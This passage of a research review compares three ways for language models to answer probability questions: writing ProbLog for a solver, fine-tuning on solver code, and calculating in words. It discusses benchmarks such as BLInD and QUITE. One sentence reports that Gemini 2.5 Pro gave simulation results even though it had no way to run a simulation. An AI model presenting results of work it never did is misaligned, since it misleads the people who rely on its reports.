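The extra output also caused errors. GPT-3.5 extracted the numbers correctly for 94% of the ten-event networks when that was its only task, but for only 24% when it had to write a ProbLog program in the same response. More of its programs were invalid as well. The problem began abruptly at four events, where its accuracy with ProbLog fell from 88% to 40%. Making a separate call to the model for each step might have avoided this, but the researchers used a single call. They report results for ProbLog combined with subtasks only for GPT-3.5, so a stronger model might do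 better.

Their explanation of why Llama 3 got worse at simulation is doubtful. They argue that a subtask can help only if the model does it more accurately than the main task. They report that Llama 3 got 64% of the ten-event simulations right without the subtask, but drew only 56% of the graphs correctly when it had to do both. But their nine graph scores for Llama 3 are identical to those for GPT-3.5, which suggests a copying error. If the scores were right, Llama 3 would have answered 91% of the six-event questions correctly after drawing only 61% of the graphs correctly.

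### More natural text

Sentences about coloured events don't read like natural English, so Nafar and colleagues repeated the test on an adapted version of CLADDER, a dataset that Zhijing Jin and colleagues created in 2023 to test causal reasoning. Its texts read more naturally and describe networks of up to four variables. Most of the original questions ask for a yes or no, so the researchers wrote new ones that ask for a probability and tested the models on 100 of them.

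One of the texts is about smoking, tar deposits and lung cancer. It gives the share of smokers, the probability of high tar deposits for smokers and for nonsmokers, and the probability of lung cancer for all four combinations of smoking and tar. In ProbLog it becomes:

```
0.68::smoker.

0.67::high_tar :- \+ smoker.
0.17::high_tar :- smoker.

0.77::cancer :- \+ smoker, \+ high_tar.
0.45::cancer :- \+ smoker, high_tar.
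0.73::cancer :- smoker, \+ high_tar.
0.40::cancer :- smoker, high_tar.
```

Lung cancer has two parents here, whereas no event in the three worked examples has more than one. The model also has to recognise "nonsmokers" as the negation of "smokers". The researchers nevertheless kept the BLInD examples in the prompt and got these percentages of correct answers:

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
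|---|---|---|---|
| Python arithmetic | 96 | 91 | 26 |
| Simulation | 98 | 96 | 75 |
| ProbLog | 97 | 84 | 71 |

This is good evidence that a model can apply the examples to texts that look quite different from them, but weaker evidence for using ProbLog. Simulation did clearly better than ProbLog with Llama 3 and slightly better with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, though 100 questions are too few to draw much from the two smaller gaps. Llama 3's best score, 98%, came from Python arithmetic with both subtasks added. The questions have at most four variables, so the formulas are short enough for a good model to derive, and using an unfamiliar language adds more difficulty than it removes.

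Nafar and colleagues conclude that a question's difficulty depends on the number of variables and the depth of reasoning, not on how natural the language is. Their two datasets can't fully support this. Schrader and colleagues point out that all the text in CLADDER, like that in BLInD, comes from templates, and prompting gave much worse results when they tried it on their own dataset, which has more varied text.

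### Models that could not use the examples

The same study also contains evidence against the view. With the same prompts, Mistral 7B averaged 1% with ProbLog and Llama 2 70B averaged 2%. This is no better than guessing, since a random guess would fall within 0.01 of the right answer about 2% of the time. With Python, Mistral scored 1% and Llama 2 at most 4%. The researchers also tried Code Llama 70B, a model specialised in programming, and two of its variants, but the results did not improve. They attribute the failures to weak reasoning and an inability to keep to the format of a long solution. In the simulation task, for instance, the models ignored the format, while in the arithmetic task they followed it but still got the wrong answer.

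Three examples were enough for some models and useless for others. Size does not explain the difference, because Llama 2 and Llama 3 both have 70 billion parameters but scored 2% and 89% respectively with ProbLog. Supporters of prompting can take this as a sign that the problem disappears as general models improve, but this is little help to someone who must use a small or weak model, perhaps because patient data must stay on a hospital's own computers.

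### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of BLInD with models from 2025 or 2026. A rerun would be easy because the public repository for *Probabilistic Reasoning in Generative Large Language Models* contains the questions and the scripts for each method, but GPT-4 already left little room for improvement on BLInD. How well newer models handle harder texts is still an open question, and the available evidence is indirect.

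Some of the evidence concerns Prolog, the language that ProbLog extends. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) measured how much one worked example helps GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solve problems by writing code. The figures are percentages of correct answers on two sets of problems, with one attempt and with up to ten tries after syntax errors.

| Language | Examples | First set, 1 attempt | First set, up to 10 | Second set, 1 attempt | Second set, up to 10 |
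|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog | none | 49 | 71 | 43 | 43 |
| Prolog | one | 73 | 78 | 83 | 83 |
| Python | none | 75 | 76 | 49 | 51 |
| Python | one | 71 | 73 | 84 | 84 |

On the first set, the example greatly improved the Prolog programs but did not improve the Python programs. Retries helped nearly as much as the example, so the example probably helped mainly by preventing syntax errors in a less familiar language. On the second set, retries made almost no difference and the example helped equally in both languages, which suggests that it taught the model how to set up the problem. Both effects support the case for prompting, although none of these programs involved probabilities.

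More recent models may not need examples for the syntax. In *Case study* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a well-known collection of Prolog exercises in plain language, and it wrote the programs and tests easily. Solutions to these exercises have been online for years, so the model may have seen them in training. It also quickly learned to use LPTP, a formal system for proving that Prolog programs behave as intended, which is stronger evidence because LPTP is little known. It could prove most of the standard properties with help from a proof checker, but had trouble with those that describe what a program computes.

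Other researchers now use general models as translators in larger systems. *OrLog* (2026) describes a search method for queries that combine several conditions. An off-the-shelf Llama 3.3 70B splits each query into conditions and a logical formula, and ProbLog does the probabilistic reasoning. A language model estimates the probabilities, so the translator has no numbers to extract. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model invents everyday scenarios and translates them into Pyro, a Python-based probabilistic programming language. The programs' results then serve as training data for other models. Both designs rely on a general model translating well enough without special training, but neither paper measures this as directly as BLInD does.

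A model can also learn a language from its documentation while working on a task. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tested this with Cangjie, a programming language unfamiliar to the models. An agent that could consult the documentation, run code and learn from the results did significantly better than fine-tuned models, and better than models that only received relevant passages of documentation. The method requires good documentation and informative error messages, and was tested on only one language. It involves much more than prompting with three fixed examples, but it likewise leaves the model's weights unchanged and needs no training set of texts paired with programs.

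## The view that models need fine-tuning on solver code

Supporters of fine-tuning doubt that a few examples in a prompt are enough for realistic text. Models have probably seen little ProbLog during their initial training, as Nafar and colleagues also assume. Three examples can show a model the notation, but they don't give it practice in translating dozens of differently worded sentences, where a single inconsistent name can make the whole program useless. Fine-tuning provides this practice, and it also works with small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers.

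The main evidence comes from QUITE, the dataset with the gallstones problem, which Schrader and colleagues presented at the language processing conference EMNLP in November 2024. As far as they know, they were the first to fine-tune large language models to write ProbLog. Their fine-tuned Mistral 7B answered 54.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 19.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model that they prompted to write ProbLog. Both models date from 2024.

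### Earlier trained translators

Well before QUITE, researchers knew that translating a problem was harder than solving it. In *Solving Probability Problems in Natural Language*, Dries, Kimmig and colleagues (2017) collected 2,160 problems from textbooks and websites, on topics such as drawing marbles from bags, and designed a formal language for them. Their solver, written in ProbLog, answered 97.5% of the problems when given a correct formal version, but the whole system answered only 12.5% when starting from the English text. Its translator used handwritten rules and a small neural network trained on 200 examples to identify each number's role. The rules did not support most of the problems, and slight changes in wording could make them fail. For example, the system sometimes failed to match "male" to "men".

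In *Mapping probability word problems to executable representations* (2021), Šuster, Fivez and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,720 of these problems to write the whole formal version. In one problem, a traffic light is green for 40 seconds of each 80-second cycle, amber for 10 and red for 30, and the task is to find the probability that it is not red at a random moment. The network has to write out the cycle length, the number of seconds for each colour, the random choice of one second and the condition that this second is not red. The solver then returns 5/8. The best network, which built on the early language model BERT, solved 34.6% of the test problems, compared with 14.5% for the 2017 system.

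Šuster and colleagues also trained a network to output the probability directly. It got no answer exactly right, while a network of the same basic design that translated problems into code got 26%. Their average errors were nearly the same, at 0.204 and 0.212, because the direct network had learned only roughly how large the answers tend to be. Yang (2023), in *Exploring an LM to generate Prolog Predicates from Mathematics Questions*, found a similar advantage for code in school mathematics. The language model LLaMA 7B solved more problems after fine-tuning on Prolog programs than on written-out reasoning.

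### The networks and the text in QUITE

Schrader and colleagues started from 14 published Bayesian networks on subjects such as medicine, severe weather, car insurance and water treatment. They cut these into 30 subnetworks. Cutting a network can separate a variable from its parents, so that its table refers to variables that are no longer there. To repair this, they averaged over the missing parents. If C depends on A and B, which are independent and both fall outside the subnetwork, C gets the probabilities

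P(C) = Σ P(C | A, B) × P(A) × P(B), over all values of A and B

(The formula in their appendix has P(C | A) × P(C | B) in place of P(C | A, B), presumably a slip.)

The gallstones network is the smallest of the 30, and the largest has 13 variables. The number of premises grows much faster than the number of variables. For example, a variable with three parents that each have three values needs 27 premises. Half of the networks have at least 34 premises, and one has 119. In BLInD, the tables for ten events have only 19 rows in total.

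The variables in QUITE have 3.3 values on average, so most premises need an annotated disjunction. One premise gives the probabilities of four attitudes to risk among car owners. With slightly shorter names than in the dataset, its translation is:

```
0.02::risk_aversion(psychopathic);
0.58::risk_aversion(adventurous);
0.30::risk_aversion(normal);
0.10::risk_aversion(cautious).
```

To write the text, the researchers first filled in the template "If [conditions], then [probabilities]" for each row. They then had Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model, rewrite the sentences in more natural English, giving it explanations of the technical terms and a few examples. They wrote about 8% of the dataset by hand.

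To test the result, they ran samples from three datasets through Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant. The numerical part of QUITE scored 85 out of 100, CLADDER 45 and BLInD 34. QUITE also had the largest share of rare words and required college-level reading skills, while BLInD was suitable for 13- to 15-year-olds. Grammarly's score is a crude measure of variety, since BLInD loses many points for leaving out "the" in phrases like "purple event". But the difference in vocabulary matters for translation, because a model can copy the name `purple` from the text, whereas it has to invent a name for a car owner's attitude to risk and recognise that attitude when it is worded differently.

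Each question comes with observations of one or more variables and asks for the probability that another variable has a certain value. The test questions have 2.5 observations on average. General knowledge helps little in answering them, since GPT-4 Turbo got 3.1% right without the premises.

The training set has 20 of the networks, with 347 questions and 930 numerical premises, and the test set has 10, with 230 questions and 273 premises. The test networks are therefore smaller, with an average of 27 premises compared with 47. (The premise counts add up to 1,203, although the paper gives the total as 1,192.) Subnetworks from the same original network are always in the same set, so a model can't do well on the test by memorising names from training.

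### Translating the premises before the question

As the model works through the premises, its input grows to include all the ProbLog statements so far. The observations and the question come last because they have to reuse the names from the premises. For the observation "The accident was mild", the model might write `evidence(accident(mild)).` If the premises use the name `accident_severity` instead, ProbLog rejects the program because no statement defines `accident`.

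Consistent naming is just as important within the premises. The 27 statements for a variable with three parents mention those parents 81 times, and if the variable also has three values, there are another 81 places to get a name wrong. The English text may well use several phrases for the same thing.

The researchers chose all variable and value names in the reference programs by hand, and a simple conversion program then produced the ProbLog statements from the probability tables. The code therefore took fairly little effort, and most of the work went into checking that the English sentences matched it. Fine-tuning gives a model hundreds of examples of how a phrase becomes a name and how later statements repeat that name, whereas a model that works from instructions alone has to come up with its own naming convention and apply it consistently.

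### Low-rank adapters

Language models consist mostly of large matrices of weights. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. Full fine-tuning would adjust every entry of every matrix, which takes a lot of memory for a model with seven billion weights. Schrader and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It leaves W as it is and adds a correction:

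output = Wx + (α / r) × BAx

Here A and B are thin matrices, and training changes only these. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then A is r × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × r, where r is the rank of the adapter. Schrader and colleagues chose a rank of 64, so A and B together have 2 × 64 × 4,096 = 524,288 entries, about 3% of the 16.8 million in W.

The product BA is as large as W but much more restricted, because A first compresses the input to 64 numbers and B builds the correction from these alone. This is often enough to adapt a model to a narrow task, because most of what the model needs, such as understanding English, is already in W. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The researchers set it to 32, so the factor α / r was one half. B normally starts as all zeros, so training begins with the original model and moves away from it gradually.

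The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each step adjusted A and B to make the reference program more probable given the text. Training made twelve passes through the data on four graphics processors. The researchers chose Mistral 7B because it can take in about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, enough for a long list of premises and their translations. They used common settings without searching much for better ones, so the scores may underestimate what fine-tuning could achieve. They held back part of the training data to select the best version of the model, and ran that version on the test data only once.

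### Results with numerical premises

The table gives the percentage of test questions with each outcome. The last row is from an experiment in which the researchers supplied the translation of the premises.

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | prompted for ProbLog | 19.2 | 4.8 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B | fine-tuned on ProbLog | 54.5 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| Mistral 7B | fine-tuned, premises supplied | 87.3 | 5.8 | 6.9 |

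GPT-4's main problem was writing programs that would run. Those that ran gave the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the fine-tuned Mistral, so the whole advantage of fine-tuning in this experiment comes from producing three times as many valid programs. GPT-4 may have written valid programs mainly for the easier networks, so the 80% does not show that it understood the text better. It also had no examples in its prompt, which makes this comparison less favourable to prompting than the one on BLInD.

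The solver mattered as much as the training. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to state the probability directly, answered only 21.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered at most 37.1% correctly when it did its own calculations.

The 230 test questions cover only ten networks, so these percentages are less precise than they would be with 230 independent questions. The questions about each network, 23 on average, share the same premises, and one syntax error in those premises can make them all fail. The standard deviation is 4.8 points for the fine-tuned model's score and 7.1 points for its share of invalid programs. This variation is much too small to explain the model's lead over GPT-4.

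### Locating the errors by supplying the premises

In the last row's experiment, the fine-tuned model was given the correct ProbLog code for the premises and had to translate only the observations and the question. Its failures, counting wrong answers and invalid programs, fell from 45.5% to 12.7%, so more than two thirds of the original failures came from translating the premises. The model is quite good at turning a question into ProbLog when the correct names are already provided.

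From these figures one can estimate how often the model mistranslates a premise. If it handles the question equally well in both experiments, the premises must have been good enough in 54.5 / 87.3, or about 62%, of cases. The test networks have 27.3 premises on average. Assuming that mistakes are independent and that any one of them spoils the answer, the model gets a single premise right with probability

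0.62^(1/27.3) ≈ 0.983

This amounts to one mistake in about 58 premises, which would be a good result for most language tasks. But a network with 34 premises would then be entirely correct only 56% of the time, and one with 119 premises only 13%. To get all 119 premises right nine times out of ten, the model could make no more than about one mistake in 1,100. The assumptions are rough, since a misplaced number does not affect every question and a model that misnames a variable once is likely to do it again. Still, the calculation shows why a model can translate nearly every sentence correctly and fail on almost half the questions.

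The result also suggests a use in settings such as hospitals, where the background probabilities might stay the same for months while the observations differ for each patient. A specialist could check the translation of the premises once, and the model would then translate only the new observations and questions. The relevant score for the fine-tuned model in this case is 87.3%, though its wrong answers would still look as exact as the correct ones.

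### Direction of inference and number of premises

Schrader and colleagues also broke down the results by direction of inference. The test set contains 92 causal questions, 62 evidential ones and 26 that involve explaining away, and at least 50 questions fit none of these types. Models that calculated the answer themselves did best on causal questions and mostly failed on the other two types, but the fine-tuned model with ProbLog did not have this weakness.

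This is expected, since ProbLog does the inference in every case. To turn a causal question about gallstones and flatulence into an evidential one, the model only has to swap the two names in the `evidence` and `query` statements. There are only 26 questions on explaining away, so each counts for almost four percentage points and the exact figure for this type means little.

The fine-tuned model did, however, fail more often as the number of premises in a network grew, as did GPT-4 when it calculated with a chain of thought. Schrader and colleagues attribute their model's failures to the growing input, in which it has to keep track of everything it has translated so far. The trend alone can't confirm this explanation. As the estimate above shows, long programs would fail more often even if every premise were equally easy, because they offer more opportunities for a mistake. To separate the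 two effects, one would have to measure whether the model makes more mistakes per premise towards the end of a long text.

The researchers found no clear trend with the number of values per variable and suspect that subject matter has more influence. Annotated disjunctions are therefore probably not the main difficulty for a model trained to write them, although ten networks are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

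### Later fine-tuning on related languages

*A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2025) shares four authors with the earlier QUITE paper. It studies answer set programming (ASP), another declarative language with a syntax close to Prolog's. An ASP program describes all the candidate solutions to a puzzle and then adds constraints that rule some of them out. ASP has no probabilities, but it raises the same problem of translating many sentences into one consistent program. The paper uses puzzles about, for instance, who walks which dog at what time.

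The researchers avoided the months of manual checking by having a language model write five translations of each clue and using the solver to discard those that contained errors or excluded the puzzle's known solution. The rest, a little over 1,500 examples from the larger of two source models, served as training data. The table shows the percentage of 74 test puzzles that each model solved before and after fine-tuning. The researchers tried each model with a simple two-example prompt and with an elaborate series of six prompts that other researchers had written for these puzzles.

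| Model | Simple prompt | Elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.1 → 55.4 | 56.8 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.6 → 23.0 | 51.4 → 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 → 21.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 → 24.3 | 31.1 → 24.3 |

With the simple prompt, fine-tuning improved every model, including the two small ones, which had solved no puzzles before training. This strongly supports fine-tuning when the form of the problems isn't known in advance. But the elaborate prompt alone helped Llama 3.3 70B about as much as fine-tuning did, and it helped both Qwen models more. Combining the elaborate prompt with fine-tuning gave the best result. For a large model and a familiar type of problem, fine-tuning seems to be a useful supplement to a good prompt rather than a replacement for it.

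The trained models also did better on a second set of unseen puzzles, many of them larger. With the elaborate prompt, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 33.9% to 55.5%. This matters because a fine-tuned translator is worth the effort only if it still works when the problems change.

Other researchers have trained small models to write Prolog. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2025) say models make typical mistakes, such as calling built-in functions that don't exist or writing Prolog as if it were a list of steps, because their training data contains little Prolog. They ran each program the model wrote and rewarded the model for correct results, so they needed the answers to the problems but no reference programs. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) takes a similar approach with another fairly small model and treats supervised fine-tuning as the baseline.

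Pennino and colleagues tested their model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, on school mathematics problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of four attempts produced a correct program. Without any examples in the prompt, training raised the model's score from 63.7% to 88.2%. It scored slightly higher than two much larger models without special training, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder (87.3%) and Llama 3.3 70B (83.9%).

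The result supports the claim that a small trained model can match a large general one, but not the paper's broader claim that "no amount of scale will compensate for data that does not exist", since the 32-billion-parameter model came within a point of the trained one through scale alone. A single example in the prompt also made up much of the difference, raising the small model's score from 63.7% to 81.4% before any training.

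## The view that the model can calculate without a solver

A model that calculates the answer itself writes no program, so there is nothing for a solver to reject. Inconsistent names, which would break a ProbLog program, do no harm. The model can also skip premises that the question doesn't need. If we know that a patient has gallstones, the probability of a very high amylase level is the last number in premise 4, and the model can look it up. A ProbLog program runs only if every statement is valid, even those the question doesn't need.

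QUITE offers some support for this argument. When Schrader and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo calculate in words, it answered 37.1% of the test questions correctly, about twice as many as when it wrote ProbLog without examples. Most of those programs were invalid, but only 1.3% of its calculations in words failed to give a valid answer.

Supporters can also point out that the results that count most against this view come from older models. The models of 2024 often got long calculations wrong, but models that reason at length before answering can now do arithmetic that earlier models could not.

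### Results from 2024

Nafar and colleagues tested models without tools on the same 900 BLInD questions they used for ProbLog. The models either stated the probability directly or wrote a chain of thought first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four network sizes and the average over all nine sizes.

| Model | Method | 2 events | 3 events | 5 events | 10 events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
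| GPT-4 | direct answer, no examples | 44 | 23 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | chain of thought, no examples | 79 | 63 | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | chain of thought, three examples | 78 | 64 | 25 | 7 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | direct answer, no examples | 31 | 21 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | chain of thought, three examples | 63 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | direct answer, no examples | 33 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
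| GPT-3.5 | chain of thought, three examples | 52 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 12 |

GPT-4 struggled both to get the formula right and to calculate the result, and a model without a solver has to do both well. When GPT-4 used Python for the arithmetic, its score for two events rose from 78% to 100%, so its mistakes there were in the calculation. For ten events its score stayed at 7%, because the difficulty there was the formula.

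The table leaves out direct answers with three examples in the prompt. For that method, Nafar and colleagues report the same nine scores for all three models, none above 3%. The models may have given the same useless answer to every question, or someone may have copied a row by mistake. Either way, these scores can't support the paper's conclusion that examples without explanations make direct answers worse.

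Schrader and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on QUITE. One contained only the premises, the observations and the question. The other, CausalCoT, came from the creators of CLADDER and instructed the model to work out the graph, identify the type of question and calculate step by step. Schrader's team also fine-tuned two models to give the probability without intermediate steps. The last column of the table shows the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the correct probability that gives extra weight to large mistakes. A missing answer is counted as 50%.

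| Model | Method | Correct (%) | No valid answer (%) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | question only | 36.7 | 5.7 | 0.304 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CausalCoT | 37.1 | 1.3 | 0.326 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | question only | 9.6 | 13.1 | 0.441 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | CausalCoT | 7.0 | 10.0 | 0.486 |
| Llama 3 8B | question only | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3 8B | CausalCoT | 11.4 | 0.9 | 0.403 |
| Mistral 7B | fine-tuned to write the number | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.327 |
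| Llama 2 7B | fine-tuned with a numerical output | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.369 |
| none | always answer 50% | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.363 |

Mixtral and Llama 3 had larger errors on average than always guessing 50% would give. The fine-tuned Llama 2 did about as well as always guessing 50%, so it had learned almost nothing about the individual questions.

The scoring was strict about rounding, which put models that calculate without a solver at a disadvantage. ProbLog's answer to the amylase question is 0.011316, and a model that answered 0.0113 would be marked wrong because its error would exceed one part in ten thousand. Schrader and colleagues found many rounding errors, but rounding can't produce a typical error of 0.3, so most of the wrong answers must have had more serious faults. GPT-4 and the other prompted models also made calculation mistakes. Sometimes they stopped because the mathematics was too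 complex, or wrongly answered that the text didn't contain enough information.

### Seven reasoning models and one small network

In January 2026, Rodriguez (2026), in *How do language models solve Bayesian network inference?*, gave one question to seven models that reason at length before answering. The network has four variables with two values each. V0 is a parent of the other three, and V1 is also a parent of V3. The task is to find the probability that V3 has its second value if V1 has its first. V2 doesn't matter, and V0 is unobserved, so a model has to consider both of its values:

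V0 has its first value: 0.5072 × 0.3110 = 0.15774

V0 has its second value: 0.4928 × 0.0704 = 0.03469

(0.15774 × 0.9393 + 0.03469 × 0.1110) / (0.15774 + 0.03469) = 0.7900

All seven models got this right without tools. In a second experiment, Rodriguez asked them to write Python code for the same question, and every program returned the correct answer. The table shows how many tokens each model wrote, including its reasoning.

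| Model | Calculating in words | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7,576 | 5,885 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7,623 | 13,353 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10,004 | 11,799 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12,432 | 5,663 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14,786 | 2,793 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18,721 | 19,864 |
| Kimi K2 | 39,224 | 27,339 |

Most of this text was unnecessary. Six of the models wrote down the formula for the full joint distribution and summed it, and only two of those six reused the products that appear in both the numerator and the denominator. GPT-5.2 divided the problem into two smaller ones. It first found that V0 has its first value with probability 0.8197, given the observation, and then used this figure to calculate the probability for V3. (Rodriguez could read only summaries of the reasoning of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the description of their methods is less certain.)

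The models also kept checking their arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 recalculated simple products dozens of times, and Kimi K2 carried out a long division to more than 100 decimal places. The prompt, which required at least four decimal places, may have encouraged this.

Even when asked for code, most of the models worked out the answer by hand, or at least checked their approach that way, before writing the program. The prompt mentioned two Python libraries for Bayesian networks, but all seven models wrote the formula in plain Python instead. Rodriguez's own solution with one of these libraries takes about 640 tokens, and every model used more than four times as many.

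The experiment shows that current models can do this kind of calculation, but it gives little evidence of how reliably they do it, because it used only one question about one small network. Even if each model had only a 70% chance of being right, all seven would succeed about one time in twelve. Rodriguez also gave the models the probability tables, so they didn't have to extract the numbers from English sentences, as they would in BLInD and QUITE.

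### Larger tests

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, used random networks of ten yes-or-no variables, each with up to two parents, and 8,000 test questions of each type. They too supplied the probability tables. They trained versions of the 2024 model Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Some were trained by supervised fine-tuning to answer immediately. Others wrote out a calculation first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with most of the reward depending on whether the final probabilities were correct to two decimal places.

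On questions that involve an observation, reinforcement learning gave better results for the two larger models. The largest model did better when prompted to reason, without any training, than after fine-tuning to answer immediately. Mistral's 21.5% on QUITE is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do without a solver, because the training for that experiment left out the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning also changed how the two larger models calculated. They more often summed out one or two variables at a time instead of writing down one enormous sum. The difference is easiest to see in a chain of ten yes-or-no events, each depending only on the one before. To find the probability of the last event from the full joint distribution, a model has to add 512 products of ten numbers each, which takes 4,608 multiplications. But it can also go along the chain and find the probability of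 each event from that of the previous one:

P(next) = P(next | previous) × P(previous) + P(next | not previous) × P(not previous)

The second method takes nine steps of two multiplications each, 18 in total. To have a 90% chance of getting them all right, a model can make no more than about one mistake per 170 multiplications. With the first method, the limit is about one per 44,000. Choosing a good method helps far more than any likely improvement in arithmetic.

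The smallest model instead learned to guess, usually without calculating, because its calculations almost never led to a correct answer and so earned little reward. On counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if some variable had been different, reinforcement learning did not beat direct answers for any model. Lu and colleagues suggest that this training works only if the model can already solve some of the problems.

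Newer models do well on a different kind of task. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests models on invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the initial probability of each class, all the probability distributions linking classes to experimental results, and the results so far. It had to calculate the posterior, which is the probability of each class given those results. This is evidential inference, one of GPT-4's weaknesses on QUITE.

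Without reasoning, all five open-weight models in this test failed. Three of them have a reasoning mode, and with it they calculated the posteriors almost exactly, however many experiments there were. One of the three, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, identified the right protein as accurately as a program that applied Bayes' theorem perfectly. The remaining mistakes were mostly numerical slips. Like Rodriguez's models, the three models often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct answer.

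Filbry and colleagues also created a harder version in which the probabilities have no exact formula and a program has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. Its answers included simulation results even though it had no way to run a simulation. Once the researchers gave it access to Python, it ran a real simulation and its answers were close to the correct ones.

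*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models estimate probabilities from data. The models saw a list of past cases, each with a few yes-or-no features and an outcome, and estimated how likely the outcome was in a new case. When they reasoned before answering, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave perfect results with at most one feature. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five.

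These errors don't necessarily mean that the models calculated badly. The outcome depended only on how many features a case had, a rule the prompt didn't mention. When Sun and colleagues instead scored the answers against the frequencies for the exact combination of features, the errors were smaller. The models had probably assumed a different rule, and a solver would not have corrected that assumption.

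### Training probabilistic judgement into the weights

A solver can also be used during training but not when people use the model. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (June 2026) describes Program-based Posterior Training, which trains a model on answers from Pyro programs. A typical scenario is a series of matches between teams, with questions about how strong a player is or who will win next. The program describes how strength affects results, and running it gives a posterior distribution for each question. The researchers created almost 15,000 scenarios about sports, healthcare and general topics, with about 60,000 questions.

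They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B to reproduce the whole distribution. Every answer is on a scale from 0 to 100, and training minimises

L = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the program gives to the number k, and qₖ is the probability that the model gives to writing that number. The sum is smallest when the two distributions are the same. The model therefore learns how uncertain it should be as well as which answer is most likely.

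After training, Llama 3's answers came much closer to the programs' answers, even for patterns of evidence absent from the training data. Training on sports alone also improved its answers about healthcare. On sports questions that people had also answered, the squared correlation between its answers and human judgements rose from 0.51 to 0.78, about the same as for probabilistic programs written for those questions (0.77).

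The training also improved calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the average mismatch fell from 0.281 to 0.112. Simply rescaling the untrained model's confidence reduced it about as much, to 0.100, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.069. Accuracy on MMLU rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%.

On the invented scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than even the untrained Llama 3. But the scenarios don't state all the probabilities, so each program contains assumptions that a language model made up. Gemini's answers may have rested on different but equally reasonable assumptions, so the comparison is weaker evidence against it than it first appears.

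In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe how researchers at Google used a similar idea for recommendations. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, few enough for an ordinary program to update the probability of each exactly.

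This program, the Bayesian assistant, chose the right flight 81% of the time in the last round. Language models did much worse and often stopped improving after the first round. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on recommendations from either an assistant that knew the user's preferences and was always right, or the Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds.

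Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses worked better than training on the right answers. Models trained on the guesses made the same choice as the Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time and also improved at recommending hotels and products in an online shop. In the Pyro experiments, training on full distributions also gave better results than training on their averages. A model seems to learn more about handling uncertainty from examples that include the right amount of uncertainty than from examples that give only the best answer.

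Better estimates don't automatically lead to better decisions, however. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B to estimate the probability of severe hail, with correct answers from a 56-variable network. The model's estimates improved, but when it decided in a separate conversation whether to issue a warning, its decisions improved much less.

These methods are useful for judgements that nobody could calculate exactly from the text, but they don't replace a solver when the text states all the probabilities. For the amylase question, ProbLog gives 1.13% or 1.14%, depending on whether the observation of flatulence is included. A model that answers in whole numbers from 0 to 100 would give 1% in both cases.

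### The case for keeping the solver

Calculating in words is expensive and can be slow, even for a small network. At the prices Rodriguez lists, an answer about the four-variable network cost between 1 cent and 28 cents, and some responses took more than ten minutes. ProbLog would do the calculation in a few milliseconds, but the model would still have to write the program. Rodriguez's seven models used only 21% fewer tokens in total when they wrote code, so a solver saves many tokens only if the model leaves the calculation to it. The saving is greater when people can reuse one program for many questions.

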